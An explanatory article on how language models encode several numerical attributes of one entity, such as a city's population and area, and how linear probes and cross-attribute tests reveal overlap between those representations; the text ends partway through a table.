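# How language models represent several numerical attributes of one entity, and why those representations overlap

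## What it means for a model to hold several numbers about one entity

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. During training, it learns facts about entities, which are the people, places and things that the text describes. Many of these facts are numbers, called numerical attributes of the entity. For example, the philosopher Karl Popper has a birth year and a death year, and the city of San Diego has a population, an area, an elevation, a latitude and a longitude.

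In the real world, these numbers do not vary independently. Cities with more people tend to cover more ground. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.574, on a scale from −1 to 1, between area and population across 9,722 places in the public database Wikidata. A correlation in real-world data is called a natural correlation. It raises the question of whether a model's records of San Diego's population and area stay separate or mix. To understand that question, we need to know where in the model such records could be and what "mix" would mean there.

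### From a prompt to an activation

A model given the prompt "What is the population of San Diego?" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The split varies between models; this example assumes eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the question mark. The model then uses a table to replace each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 5,120 entries. At this point the vector for "Diego" is the same in every text, whether the name belongs to a city or a footballer.

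The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer makes two additions to the vector of each token. The attention step computes a set of weights over that token and all the tokens before it, forms a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result. The feed-forward step then works on each token's vector alone and adds a second update. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector of one token after layer $\ell$, then

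$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}.$$

Attention gives the vector at each word access only to that word and the ones before it. The vector at "Diego" can therefore contain information from both "San" and "population", which come earlier in the question, but the vector at "population" can't contain anything about San Diego. If the prompt were only "San Diego", nothing before "Diego" would indicate which attribute the user wanted.

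After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the question mark into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so an answer such as "1.4 million" takes several passes.

An activation is the vector for one token after one layer. Researchers also call it a hidden state or a representation. A model with 40 layers produces 320 activations for these eight tokens, so a researcher looking for the population of San Diego has to specify which activation they mean.

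Activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, whereas the weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same from prompt to prompt. "The model holds San Diego's population" can therefore mean that the weights are enough to produce the number, or that a particular activation carries it. Ferrando and colleagues relay one account of how weights and activations connect, in which the feed-forward step works as a memory lookup. In this account, one weight matrix responds to patterns in the incoming vector, and each response scales a stored vector that the layer then adds. A pattern that picks out San Diego could bring facts about the city into the activation at "Diego" this way.

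### Directions and subspaces

None of the 5,120 entries in an activation need correspond to population on its own. A widespread working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that models encode features as directions instead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the geometry: an activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries, and a feature is a direction in that space. To read the value of an activation $x$ along a direction $u$, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums:

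$$u \cdot x = u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + \dots + u_dx_d.$$

If $u$ were a population direction, this sum would be highest for Tokyo, lower for San Diego, and lower still for a village. We can also change the value by adding a multiple of $u$ to the activation while the model runs.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines what it means for a vector to represent a yes-or-no attribute. Adding any positive multiple of the vector must make the attribute more probable, and must not change any causally separable attribute, meaning roughly any attribute that could vary while the first stayed fixed. The second condition is harder to meet, and entanglement would violate it. For numbers, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, also require larger values to lie further along the vector's direction, and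 they call such a representation monotonic.

A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions. A location on a map needs two directions, one for latitude and one for longitude. An attribute that is a single number might still take several directions to recover well, and Heinzerling and Inui use the word "direction" for any such low-dimensional subspace. Keeping "direction" for a single line is less confusing.

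### Correlation, rank correlation and R²

Most of the evidence on this subject is reported as one of three statistics, which can give very different results on the same data. Here are five invented cities with two invented sets of population estimates.

| City | Population (thousands) | Area (km²) | Estimate A (thousands) | Estimate B (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averne | 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
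| Brill | 200 | 150 | 400 | 300 |
| Corvane | 300 | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Dunmere | 400 | 250 | 800 | 400 |
| Estwick | 1,500 | 200 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close two columns come to a straight-line relation. For each city one takes the distance of each value from its column's mean, multiplies the two distances, and sums over the cities; a scaling factor then keeps the result between −1 and 1:

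$$r = \frac{\sum (y_i-\bar y)(z_i-\bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2\,\sum (z_i-\bar z)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between population and area is 0.50. The Spearman (rank) correlation is calculated the same way, but with each value replaced by its rank, starting at 1 for the smallest. It is 0.80. The two differ because of Estwick, whose population is far off any straight line through the other four cities but ranks only one place above Dunmere's.

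R² asks how near the estimates come to the true values themselves. It compares the squared errors of the estimates $\hat y_i$ with the squared errors of someone who guesses the mean every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect set of estimates scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that goes negative.

Estimate A doubles every population. Its Pearson and Spearman correlations with the true populations are both exactly 1, but its R² is −0.96, which is worse than answering 500,000 for all five cities. Estimate B puts the three smallest cities in the wrong order, which lowers its Spearman correlation to 0.70. Its R² is still 0.95 because it gets Estwick right, and Estwick accounts for about three quarters of the total squared distance from the mean.

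This matters a good deal for attributes such as population, where a few values are far larger than the rest. Spearman correlation also uses only rankings, which have no units, so it can compare an estimate in thousands of people with an area in square kilometres. R² would be meaningless there because the units differ. However, a high Spearman correlation does not guarantee that any of the numbers is right.

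### Three meanings of "entangled"

Suppose somebody finds a direction that gives San Diego's population, and the value along it also predicts area across many cities. Saying that the model entangles population and area could mean at least three different things, each of which calls for different evidence.

**Correlated facts.** Even if the model stored population and area along perpendicular directions, the value along the population direction would still predict area, just as someone who knows that San Diego has 1.4 million people can guess that it covers more ground than a village. This correlation is a property of cities, which the model has learned. The prediction should therefore be compared with the natural correlation between population and area, and tested to see whether it still holds among cities of equal population. Partial correlation makes this test possible without finding such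 cities, by removing from two quantities what each shares with a third.

The model might use a **shared code**, in which one direction represents whichever quantity the prompt asks about. Position along it would represent population when the prompt is "What is the population of San Diego?" and area when the prompt is "What is the area of San Diego?" Heinzerling and Inui suggest a similar possibility, in which a subspace represents a generic range from small to large and the model translates it into people, metres or years depending on context. A shared code would not require the attributes to be correlated in the world. It would work just as well for elevation, which has almost no correlation with population (−0.093 in the Wikidata figures of Takagi and colleagues). Population and area would not need to be present together either, since the direction carries one value at a time. If the model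 uses a shared code, a direction found with one question should still work when the question changes, even if the two attributes have little to do with each other.

**Joint storage.** The activation at "Diego" might carry both numbers at once, along directions that are distinct but not perpendicular. Let $p$ and $a$ be San Diego's population and area, each measured as a distance above the average city, and let the activation be $x = p\,u_p + a\,u_a$, where $u_p$ and $u_a$ are directions of length 1. If they were perpendicular, the value along $u_p$ would be exactly $p$. If they meet at an angle of about 53 degrees, so that $u_p \cdot u_a = 0.6$, it is

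$$u_p \cdot x = p + 0.6\,a.$$

With $p = 3$ and $a = 2$, the result is 4.2 instead of 3. It would be correct for a city with the same population and an average area.

The two numbers can still be read separately when their directions overlap in this way. In two dimensions, put $u_p$ at (1, 0) and $u_a$ at (0.6, 0.8). The direction (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to $u_a$, so the representation's dot product with it is $p$, whatever the area. This direction for reading population differs from $u_p$, the direction along which the representation moves when population changes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same point about yes-or-no features: the direction that best separates the two classes and the direction along which the feature changes coincide when the feature is uncorrelated with others, but can otherwise differ. Editing the representation along (1, −0.75) also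 changes area, reducing it by 0.6 units for every unit added to population.

Some overlap may be unavoidable. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for at most 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) analyses superposition, in which activations store more features than there are neurons. Some of the directions then cannot be perpendicular to each other. This does not show that population and area in particular overlap, so the evidence for joint storage has to come from the activations. Both attributes must be recoverable from the same activation, for the same question, along directions with a measurable angle between them.

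All three can hold at once, and no single kind of measurement settles the matter. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish correlational evidence, which concerns what one can predict from an activation, from interventional evidence, which concerns what changes in the output when somebody alters the activation. They also distinguish edits that don't interact from edits that each change only one attribute. The joint effect of two edits can equal the sum of their separate effects even when each edit changes several attributes. They also note that if two attributes always varied together in the data, no method could separate them without further assumptions. Population and area are well short of that limit, though birth year and the year a person started work come much closer to it.

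### What goes wrong when attributes mix

The most immediate problem is with the probe, a simple model (here a linear one) fitted to predict an attribute from activations. Its estimate for one concept can absorb the contribution of others that occur alongside it, which *ICON decomposition* (2026) calls "concept entanglement". A population probe that relies partly on area will look good on most cities, because area is usually a fair guide to population. But anyone who uses it to study how the model handles population will be studying a mixture of population and area.

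Editing one attribute in an activation can also change another unintentionally. For example, after someone raises San Diego's population, the model may also give a larger area. How far this counts as an error depends on the pair of attributes. A city's population can double within the same boundaries, so it is reasonable to want its area to stay the same. But the human life span ties a person's birth year to their death year, as Heinzerling and Inui observe, so one could reasonably argue that moving Popper's birth from 1902 to 1957 should also move his death.

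Mixing could also affect the model's own answers if its estimate of one attribute depends partly on another. When the training text contains little about a town, an estimate based on the correlation between attributes may be the best available guess, but it will be wrong for towns that don't fit the correlation. In the table above, Dunmere has a larger area than Estwick but little more than a quarter of its population. Estimating population from area would rank Dunmere above Estwick, and the overall rank correlation with the true populations would still be 0.80.

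## Reading one number from a model's activations

A linear probe for population reads an activation $x$ along a direction $w$, whose entries are called weights, and adds a constant $b$ to give its estimate:

$$\hat y = w \cdot x + b.$$

The language model itself stays unchanged. Researchers fit only the weights and the constant, using entities for which they already have a number.

### From a list of names to a score

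Heinzerling and Inui studied Llama 2 and two other open models, Falcon and Mistral. Their procedure is typical:

1. Choose the entities. They took six attributes that are common in Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each they drew 1,000 popular entities at random. An entity counted as popular if it was in the top tenth on a combined ranking of Wikidata links and Wikipedia article length.
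2. Write a prompt for each entity, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" or "How high is Sondrio?"
3. Run the model and save one activation per prompt. They used the last token of the entity's name, at a layer about 30% of the way through the model.
4. Pair each activation with the number that the probe should predict, called its label.
5. Fit the weights on these pairs.
6. Apply the probe to entities that played no part in the fitting, and compare its estimates with their labels.

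The choice of token in step 3 limits what the probe can find. In the question "In what year was Karl Popper born?", the word "born" comes after the name, so the activation at "Popper" can't depend on it. Takagi and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, which follows every word of the question.

Step 4 also requires choosing a scale for the labels. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), which probes numerals written in the text, uses the logarithm of each number as its label. This keeps a few huge values from dominating the fit.

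### Why ordinary regression overfits

Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training examples. With Llama 2 13B, step 3 produces 1,000 activations of 5,120 entries each, so the probe has 5,121 numbers to adjust and only 1,000 labels to match. It can match any labels, including random ones, unless some of the activations are combinations of others.

Four invented people with two-entry activations show the problem on a small scale.

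| Person | Activation | Birth year | Decades from 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | (2, 1) | 1950 | 5 |
| Brandt | (−2, 1) | 1930 | 3 |
| Castel | (2, −1) | 1870 | −3 |
| Duval | (−2, −1) | 1850 | −5 |

Suppose we fit the probe on only Adler and Brandt. We can adjust three numbers (two weights and the constant) to match two labels. The formula $1940 + 5x_1$ gives both birth years exactly, but it puts Castel's birth in 1950 and Duval's in 1930, both 80 years too late. If we swapped Adler's and Brandt's labels, $1940 - 5x_1$ would fit the wrong labels equally well. A perfect fit on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain birth years.

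### Ridge regression, principal components and PLS

The three usual remedies all restrict the weights. Below, $X$ is the table of activations with one row per entity, $y$ is the column of labels, and every column has had its mean subtracted.

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

With all four people in the training set and $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary regression, and the weights are (0.5, 4), which give every birth year exactly. With $\lambda = 4$, the weights become (0.4, 2). The first shrinks by a fifth and the second by half, because ridge regression shrinks weights least where the activations vary most, and the first entry varies more from person to person. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation: they leave out some of the training examples, predict them from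 the rest, and keep the value of $\lambda$ that predicts best.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions before any fitting. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the next most variable direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The regression uses only the first few of these directions, called components. PCA does not use the labels, so the first components may predict them poorly. In the example, the first component is the first entry, which has little to do with birth year, and a regression on it alone has an R² of 0.06. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, report a similar gap for written decimals, which a linear model recovers with an R² of at least 0.95 although the first component accounts for at most 40% of the variance.

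Partial least squares (PLS) also reduces the number of dimensions, but it uses the labels to choose them. Its first direction is the one along which the activations covary most with the label, and we can find it by multiplying each column of $X$ by the labels and summing:

$$X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cdot5 - 2\cdot3 + 2\cdot(-3) - 2\cdot(-5) \\ 1\cdot5 + 1\cdot3 - 1\cdot(-3) - 1\cdot(-5)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

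Only the direction matters, so we can use (1, 2). Each person's score along it is $x_1 + 2x_2$, giving 4, 0, 0 and −4. The best coefficient for converting these scores to decades is the sum of each score times its label, divided by the sum of the squared scores, or 40/32 = 1.25. The estimates are then 5, 0, 0 and −5. They are correct for Adler and Duval but place both Brandt and Castel in 1900, and R² is 0.74.

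To find a second component, PLS subtracts from the activations whatever the first scores can predict and repeats the procedure on the remainder. The subtraction leaves (0, 0) for Adler and Duval, (−2, 1) for Brandt and (2, −1) for Castel. The new direction is (−2, 1), the scores along it are 0, 5, −5 and 0, and the coefficient is 0.6. This adds 3 decades to Brandt's estimate and subtracts 3 from Castel's, which makes all four estimates exact.

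In general, with $k$ components, PLS produces a matrix $W$ that turns activations into scores and a column $C$ that turns scores into predictions:

$$Z = XW, \qquad \hat y = ZC.$$

Here

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.25 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the original activations by the second column of $W$ gives the second set of scores. Multiplying $W$ by $C$ gives (0.5, 4), the same weights as ordinary regression. With as many components as the data allow, PLS overfits just as ordinary regression does, so it limits overfitting only when it uses fewer components.

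### Space and time in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted ridge probes to Llama 2's activations at the last token of names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Dante Alighieri". The labels were real coordinates and dates. They also fitted a small neural network with 256 neurons, which could have picked up relations that no linear probe can. These are the scores on held-out entities for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

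| Entities | Label | Number | R², linear probe | R², neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Coordinates | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | Coordinates | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | Death year | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
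| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe overall, and it was less accurate on New York. Accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Scores for New York were low, probably because most of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure.

In the basic setting, the model received only the name of a place. Putting a question about the coordinates before the name made little or no difference to the scores, although putting ten random tokens there lowered them. The activation for a place therefore carries both latitude and longitude even when the prompt doesn't request either. Joint storage can explain this, but a shared code alone can't, because it carries only one value at a time. The scores don't measure the angle between the latitude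 and longitude directions.

### Six attributes in a few dimensions

In 2024, Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares to find out how many directions in a model's activations it takes to predict an attribute. For Llama 2 13B, R² was at least 0.79 for five of their six attributes and 0.43 for the sixth, elevation. Birth year reached its maximum of 0.91 with seven components, and three were enough for 90% of that maximum. Falcon 7B reached only 0.75 for birth year. Across models and attributes, two to six dimensions generally gave 95% of the best score. Heinzerling and Inui report that Gurnee and Tegmark's PCA subspaces needed 50 to 100.

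They ran two controls. One shuffled the labels, so that Popper might get Nina Foch's birth year, and the other replaced the activations with random vectors. Neither produced a subspace that predicted anything, which rules out the kind of overfitting in the Adler and Brandt example.

A birth year is a single number, but its representation takes more than one dimension, possibly because the activations lie along a curve. A single direction can put the dates on such a curve roughly in order, but getting their values right requires other directions too. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits such curves to release dates and US coordinates in Llama 2 7B, using data from Gurnee and Tegmark. Its method uses the activations to predict several smooth functions of the date, whereas an ordinary probe predicts only the date.

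Whether a subspace counts as low-dimensional also depends on how many dimensions the activations vary along. Activations have thousands of entries, but estimates for various language models suggest that they vary along only about 10 to 70 dimensions in practice. Heinzerling and Inui point out that if Llama 2 7B's activations varied along only 10 dimensions, finding all the latitude information in a 10-dimensional subspace would not be surprising.

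### True values or the model's own answers

In these PLS experiments, Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 for each year or height and used its answers, right or wrong, as the probe's training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark used real-world values. Takagi and colleagues keep Heinzerling and Inui's 1,000-entity training sets but compare the probe's predictions with true values from Wikidata. In describing the fitting step, they don't specify whether the training labels were true values or the model's answers.

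If a village lies at 600 metres and the model answers 200, a probe that reads 200 from the activation is right when the label is the model's answer and wrong when the label is the true value. If the labels had been the true elevations, the low score of 0.43 could just mean that Llama 2 doesn't know how high most places are. But the labels were Llama 2's answers, so ignorance of the true heights can't explain the score by itself. Either the answers were too erratic to predict, or the information that determines them wasn't linearly readable at that token and layer.

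Conversely, a linear model fitted to activations can estimate a number more accurately than the same language model gives it in text. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, found this for statistics such as a county's unemployment rate or a firm's total assets, and a few dozen labelled examples were enough. They conclude that the activations hold more economic information than the answers show. Some of the gain could also come from the labelled examples, which let the linear model correct any consistent bias.

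If a model guesses the populations of little-known towns partly from their areas, its answers for population and area will correlate more strongly than the true figures do. A probe fitted to those answers instead of the true figures will pick up the extra correlation from its labels, regardless of the geometry of the activations.

### Control tasks

A good score can also come from the probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was predicting a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity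 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though the linear probe's control score shows that it can also memorise a lot.

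*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) adapts control tasks to numbers. In its n-gram tasks, the probe predicts a statistic of a short word sequence. The control gives each sequence a random value drawn from the real distribution. No sequence appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising the training values can't improve the test score. The same is true of probes for people's birth years or cities' populations if no entity appears in both sets. The control score should then be close to zero, and selectivity adds little to the ordinary held-out score except a check that no data has leaked between the sets.

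*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to random labels as a standard of comparison. It argues that control tasks, which use such labels, can be trivial and unlike natural language, since the best a probe can do is memorise the labels and guess the most frequent one for new words. A person's real birth year, unlike a random one, is connected with their name, their language and the events of their time, and a probe can use these connections without finding anything that resembles a timeline.

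Comparing a probe with a simpler source of information is a harder test. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) predicts the grammatical complexity of questions and compares probes with TF-IDF, which only counts words and gives rare ones more weight. TF-IDF had the highest selectivity on four of seven measures.

### Sorting by country and century

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fits probes to Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places and historical figures, using static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. These vectors assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. When the vectors for the words in a name are averaged, the probes predict coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries,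 which separate people and places that share a name, reach 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same entities, Llama 2 7B reaches about 0.9 for coordinates and 0.82 for year of death.

The comparison somewhat favors the Wikipedia vectors, because someone has already matched each name to the right entry and the dataset comes from Wikipedia. Llama 2 also places cities far more precisely, with a median error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. But the scores for year of death are statistically indistinguishable, so a high R² for a date doesn't require more than word associations.

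Gurnee and Tegmark had raised a related worry, that a model might not represent latitude, only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could then weight each country's feature by that country's latitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country. Barenholtz measured how accurate predictions based only on such groups would be. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, and predicting the average death year of each person's century gives 1.00 after rounding. The probes on Llama 2 7B did much worse within groups. Their estimates correlated with true latitude at 0.35 within countries and with true year of death at 0.12 within centuries. The median error for year of death was 95 years, on data that cover nearly 2,800 years.

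The birth-year data in Heinzerling and Inui may have a milder form of the same problem. The ten people in their printed sample were born between 1590 and 1957, so sorting them into eras alone would account for much of the variance in birth year. Controls that use shuffled labels or random vectors can't detect this, because both destroy the information about eras along with everything else.

Grouping also matters when attributes are correlated. A probe that mainly identifies someone's century will predict their birth year, death year and the year they started work about equally well. The three attributes then overlap in the probe because they share a coarse feature, but the model may still represent their finer differences separately.

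Leaving out a whole group during fitting can test whether a probe captures more than group membership. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and measured the proximity error, the share of other entities that the probe places nearer to a city's true location than it places the city. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out centuries raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and the estimates were worse than guessing the mean for every kind of vector he tried. For left-out periods of history, the R² for Llama 2 7B was 0.19.

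These results are compatible. Leaving out a continent gives the probe a larger region to fill in than leaving out a country, and R² penalises a probe more than proximity error does for shifting every city in a group by the same distance. In plots of left-out countries, Gurnee and Tegmark saw places in roughly the right relative position but the wrong absolute one. They took this as weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, but accepted that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same pattern.

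Probes for other graded quantities also fail to generalize beyond the groups they were trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports this failure for the proficiency level of language learners' essays, where topics differ between collections and confound the estimate.

### Use and ownership of a direction

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the direction when it answers a question. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) set up cases in which a model doesn't need the information being probed. In one dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, every sentence is in the past tense, so tense can't help with the task. If a probe can recover tense from a model trained on this dataset, it has found information the task didn't require. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs of use by searching for single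 neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some that track location or date quite well by themselves. Heinzerling and Inui went further and edited activations along the PLS directions to see whether the answers changed.

Nor does a good score show that the direction belongs to one attribute alone. PLS can mix two attributes even when the model keeps them apart. Suppose that the first entry of an activation is exactly the population and the second exactly the area, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.574, the Wikidata figure for places. Ordinary regression for population would find the weights (1, 0) and ignore area. But the first PLS direction depends on how each entry covaries with population, which gives

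$$X^\top y \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.574 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate from one component is therefore proportional to population plus 0.574 times area. Its R² for population is 0.89, which looks good, but its correlation with area is 0.81, well above the natural correlation between population and area. Ridge regression also mixes the two attributes, and the mixing increases with $\lambda$. A second PLS component would remove area from the estimate completely in this two-entry example, but some of it can remain when there are 5,120 noisy entries and only a few components.

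## Testing a probe for one attribute on another

If a probe fitted to population also picks up area, testing it on area should reveal this. Takagi and colleagues ran this kind of test on every combination of eight attributes in four language models.

### People, places and models

They fitted each probe on 1,000 entities. They then tested the probes on entities collected from Wikidata in April 2025: 402 people, each with a recorded birth year, death year and year of starting work, and 777 places, each with a recorded area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude. They used none of these test entities to fit the probes or choose their settings.

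The models are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-3B and 32B from Alibaba, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. In the main condition, the prompt is a fixed question for each attribute, such as "How high is Sondrio?" for elevation. In a second condition, the prompt is only the entity's name.

Each probe has two settings, the layer that supplies the activations and the rank (the number of PLS components). For each source attribute, Takagi and colleagues tried many combinations, kept the five with the highest R² on 1,000 examples of that attribute alone, and averaged the final scores over those five. They didn't use the target attribute to choose the settings, so the choice doesn't favour settings with a lot of overlap.

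### How strongly the facts correlate

To see how the attributes relate in the world, Takagi and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the two attributes in each pair, using every Wikidata entity they had collected that had both.

| Attributes | Rank correlation | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year, death year | 0.964 | 12,578 |
| Birth year, start of work | 0.980 | 8,094 |
| Death year, start of work | 0.849 | 3,936 |
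| Area, population | 0.574 | 9,722 |
| Area, elevation | 0.127 | 5,643 |
| Area, latitude | −0.263 | 10,196 |
| Area, longitude | 0.039 | 10,196 |
| Elevation, population | −0.093 | 5,587 |
| Elevation, latitude | −0.095 | 5,995 |
| Elevation, longitude | 0.009 | 5,995 |
| Population, latitude | −0.286 | 9,997 |
| Population, longitude | 0.230 | 9,997 |
| Latitude, longitude | 0.053 | 14,735 |

The years of a person's birth, first job and death correlate strongly because they fall within a few decades of each other, while the people in such data lived centuries apart. Among the attributes of places, only area and population correlate almost as strongly. More populous places also tend to lie somewhat further south and east.

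The three correlations between years can't all hold for the same group of people. If birth year correlates at 0.964 with death year and at 0.980 with start of work, the correlation between death year and start of work must be at least

$$0.964 \times 0.980 - \sqrt{(1-0.964^2)(1-0.980^2)} = 0.892,$$

but the table gives 0.849. The three figures must therefore describe different sets of people, as the numbers of entities also suggest. A natural correlation depends on which entities one includes, so the fair comparison for a probe tested on 402 people is the correlation among those 402. Takagi and colleagues calculated the correlations for their test set too, and found the same broad pattern: strong among years, moderate between area and population, and weaker but not negligible for several other pairs.

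### One cell of the matrix

The scores form a matrix with one cell for each combination of source and target. This is how to fill the cell with area as the source and population as the target:

1. Fit a PLS probe to predict area from activations for questions such as "What is the area of Texas?", using the last token of each question.
2. Run the model on "What is the population of San Diego?" and on the same question about the other 776 places, and save the activation at the last token.
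3. Apply the area probe to these activations without refitting it.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the probe's 777 outputs and the true populations.

The difference in units doesn't affect a rank correlation. On the diagonal of the matrix, source and target are the same attribute, so the score is an ordinary test of the probe.

Here are the five invented cities from earlier, with invented outputs from an area probe on questions about population.

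| City | Population (thousands) | Area (km²) | Area probe's output (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averne | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Brill | 200 | 150 | 140 |
| Corvane | 300 | 100 | 110 |
| Dunmere | 400 | 250 | 180 |
| Estwick | 1,500 | 200 | 240 |

The area probe's outputs have a rank correlation of 0.90 with population, so the score in the cell would be 0.90. They have the same rank correlation with the true areas, so the probe could equally be reading population or reading area and putting Dunmere and Estwick in the wrong order.

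### Scores within and between attributes

This table gives the average absolute correlation on the diagonal ("within") and off it ("between") for both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Within, question | Between, question | Within, name only | Between, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 | 0.251 | 0.736 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.807 | 0.291 | 0.736 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.731 | 0.196 | 0.674 | 0.178 |
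| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.766 | 0.207 | 0.728 | 0.190 |

In all four models, probes score much higher on the attribute they were trained on than on other attributes, so they are far from interchangeable. The scores on other attributes also vary a lot between pairs of attributes, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in every model. Takagi and colleagues report high scores between the three attributes that are years and moderate scores between attributes of places.

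Much of this variation is lost in the average. Eight attributes give 56 combinations with a different source and target. Six combine two attributes of people, 20 combine two attributes of places, and 30 combine one of each. If the six combinations for people matched the natural correlations above and the other 50 were zero, the average would already be 0.10.

A probe with a random direction would also score above zero, because the average ignores signs. If population were an exact linear function of activations that varied equally along 10 independent dimensions, its average absolute correlation with a random direction would be 0.26. With 70 dimensions, it would be 0.10. Estimates for real models range from 10 to 70. Real activations vary more along some dimensions than others, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they make an average of 0.2 or 0.3 hard to interpret without a baseline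 from random directions, which Takagi and colleagues don't report.

The probe fitted to start of work predicts birth year better than the probe fitted to birth year does. Takagi and colleagues infer that the model doesn't clearly separate the two attributes. However, the attributes correlate at 0.980 in the larger sample, so this could happen even if the model represented them completely separately. Suppose the start-of-work probe correlates at 0.90 with true start of work, and its errors are unrelated to birth year. It would then correlate with birth year at 0.90 × 0.980, or about 0.88. A birth-year probe that correlates with birth year at only 0.85, perhaps because its training examples were less suitable, would do worse. The method of choosing settings could also contribute, because it selects probes by R², while the matrix reports rank correlation.

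Some cells for area, population and latitude match or exceed the natural correlations, which is part of the case that models exaggerate them.

### Three explanations for a high score

A high score for the area probe on population questions could come from correlated facts, joint storage or a shared code. To compare them, let $a$ and $p$ be a place's area and population, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Ignoring noise, we can write the area probe's output on a population question as

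$$\hat y = \alpha a + \beta p.$$

The correlation of this output with the true population is

$$r(\hat y, p) = \frac{\alpha\rho + \beta}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2+2\alpha\beta\rho}}.$$

If the facts are correlated but the representations don't overlap, the activation still carries the area when the question is about population, and the probe reads it without interference from population, so $\beta = 0$ and the score equals the natural correlation. If both attributes are stored together along overlapping directions, population also affects the area reading; the table below uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$. If the attributes share a code, the direction that carries area when the question is about area carries population when the question is about population, so $\alpha = 0$ and the score is 1.

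The same calculation for other pairs gives very different results:

| Source and target | Natural correlation | Score from correlated facts | Score from joint storage | Score from a shared code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
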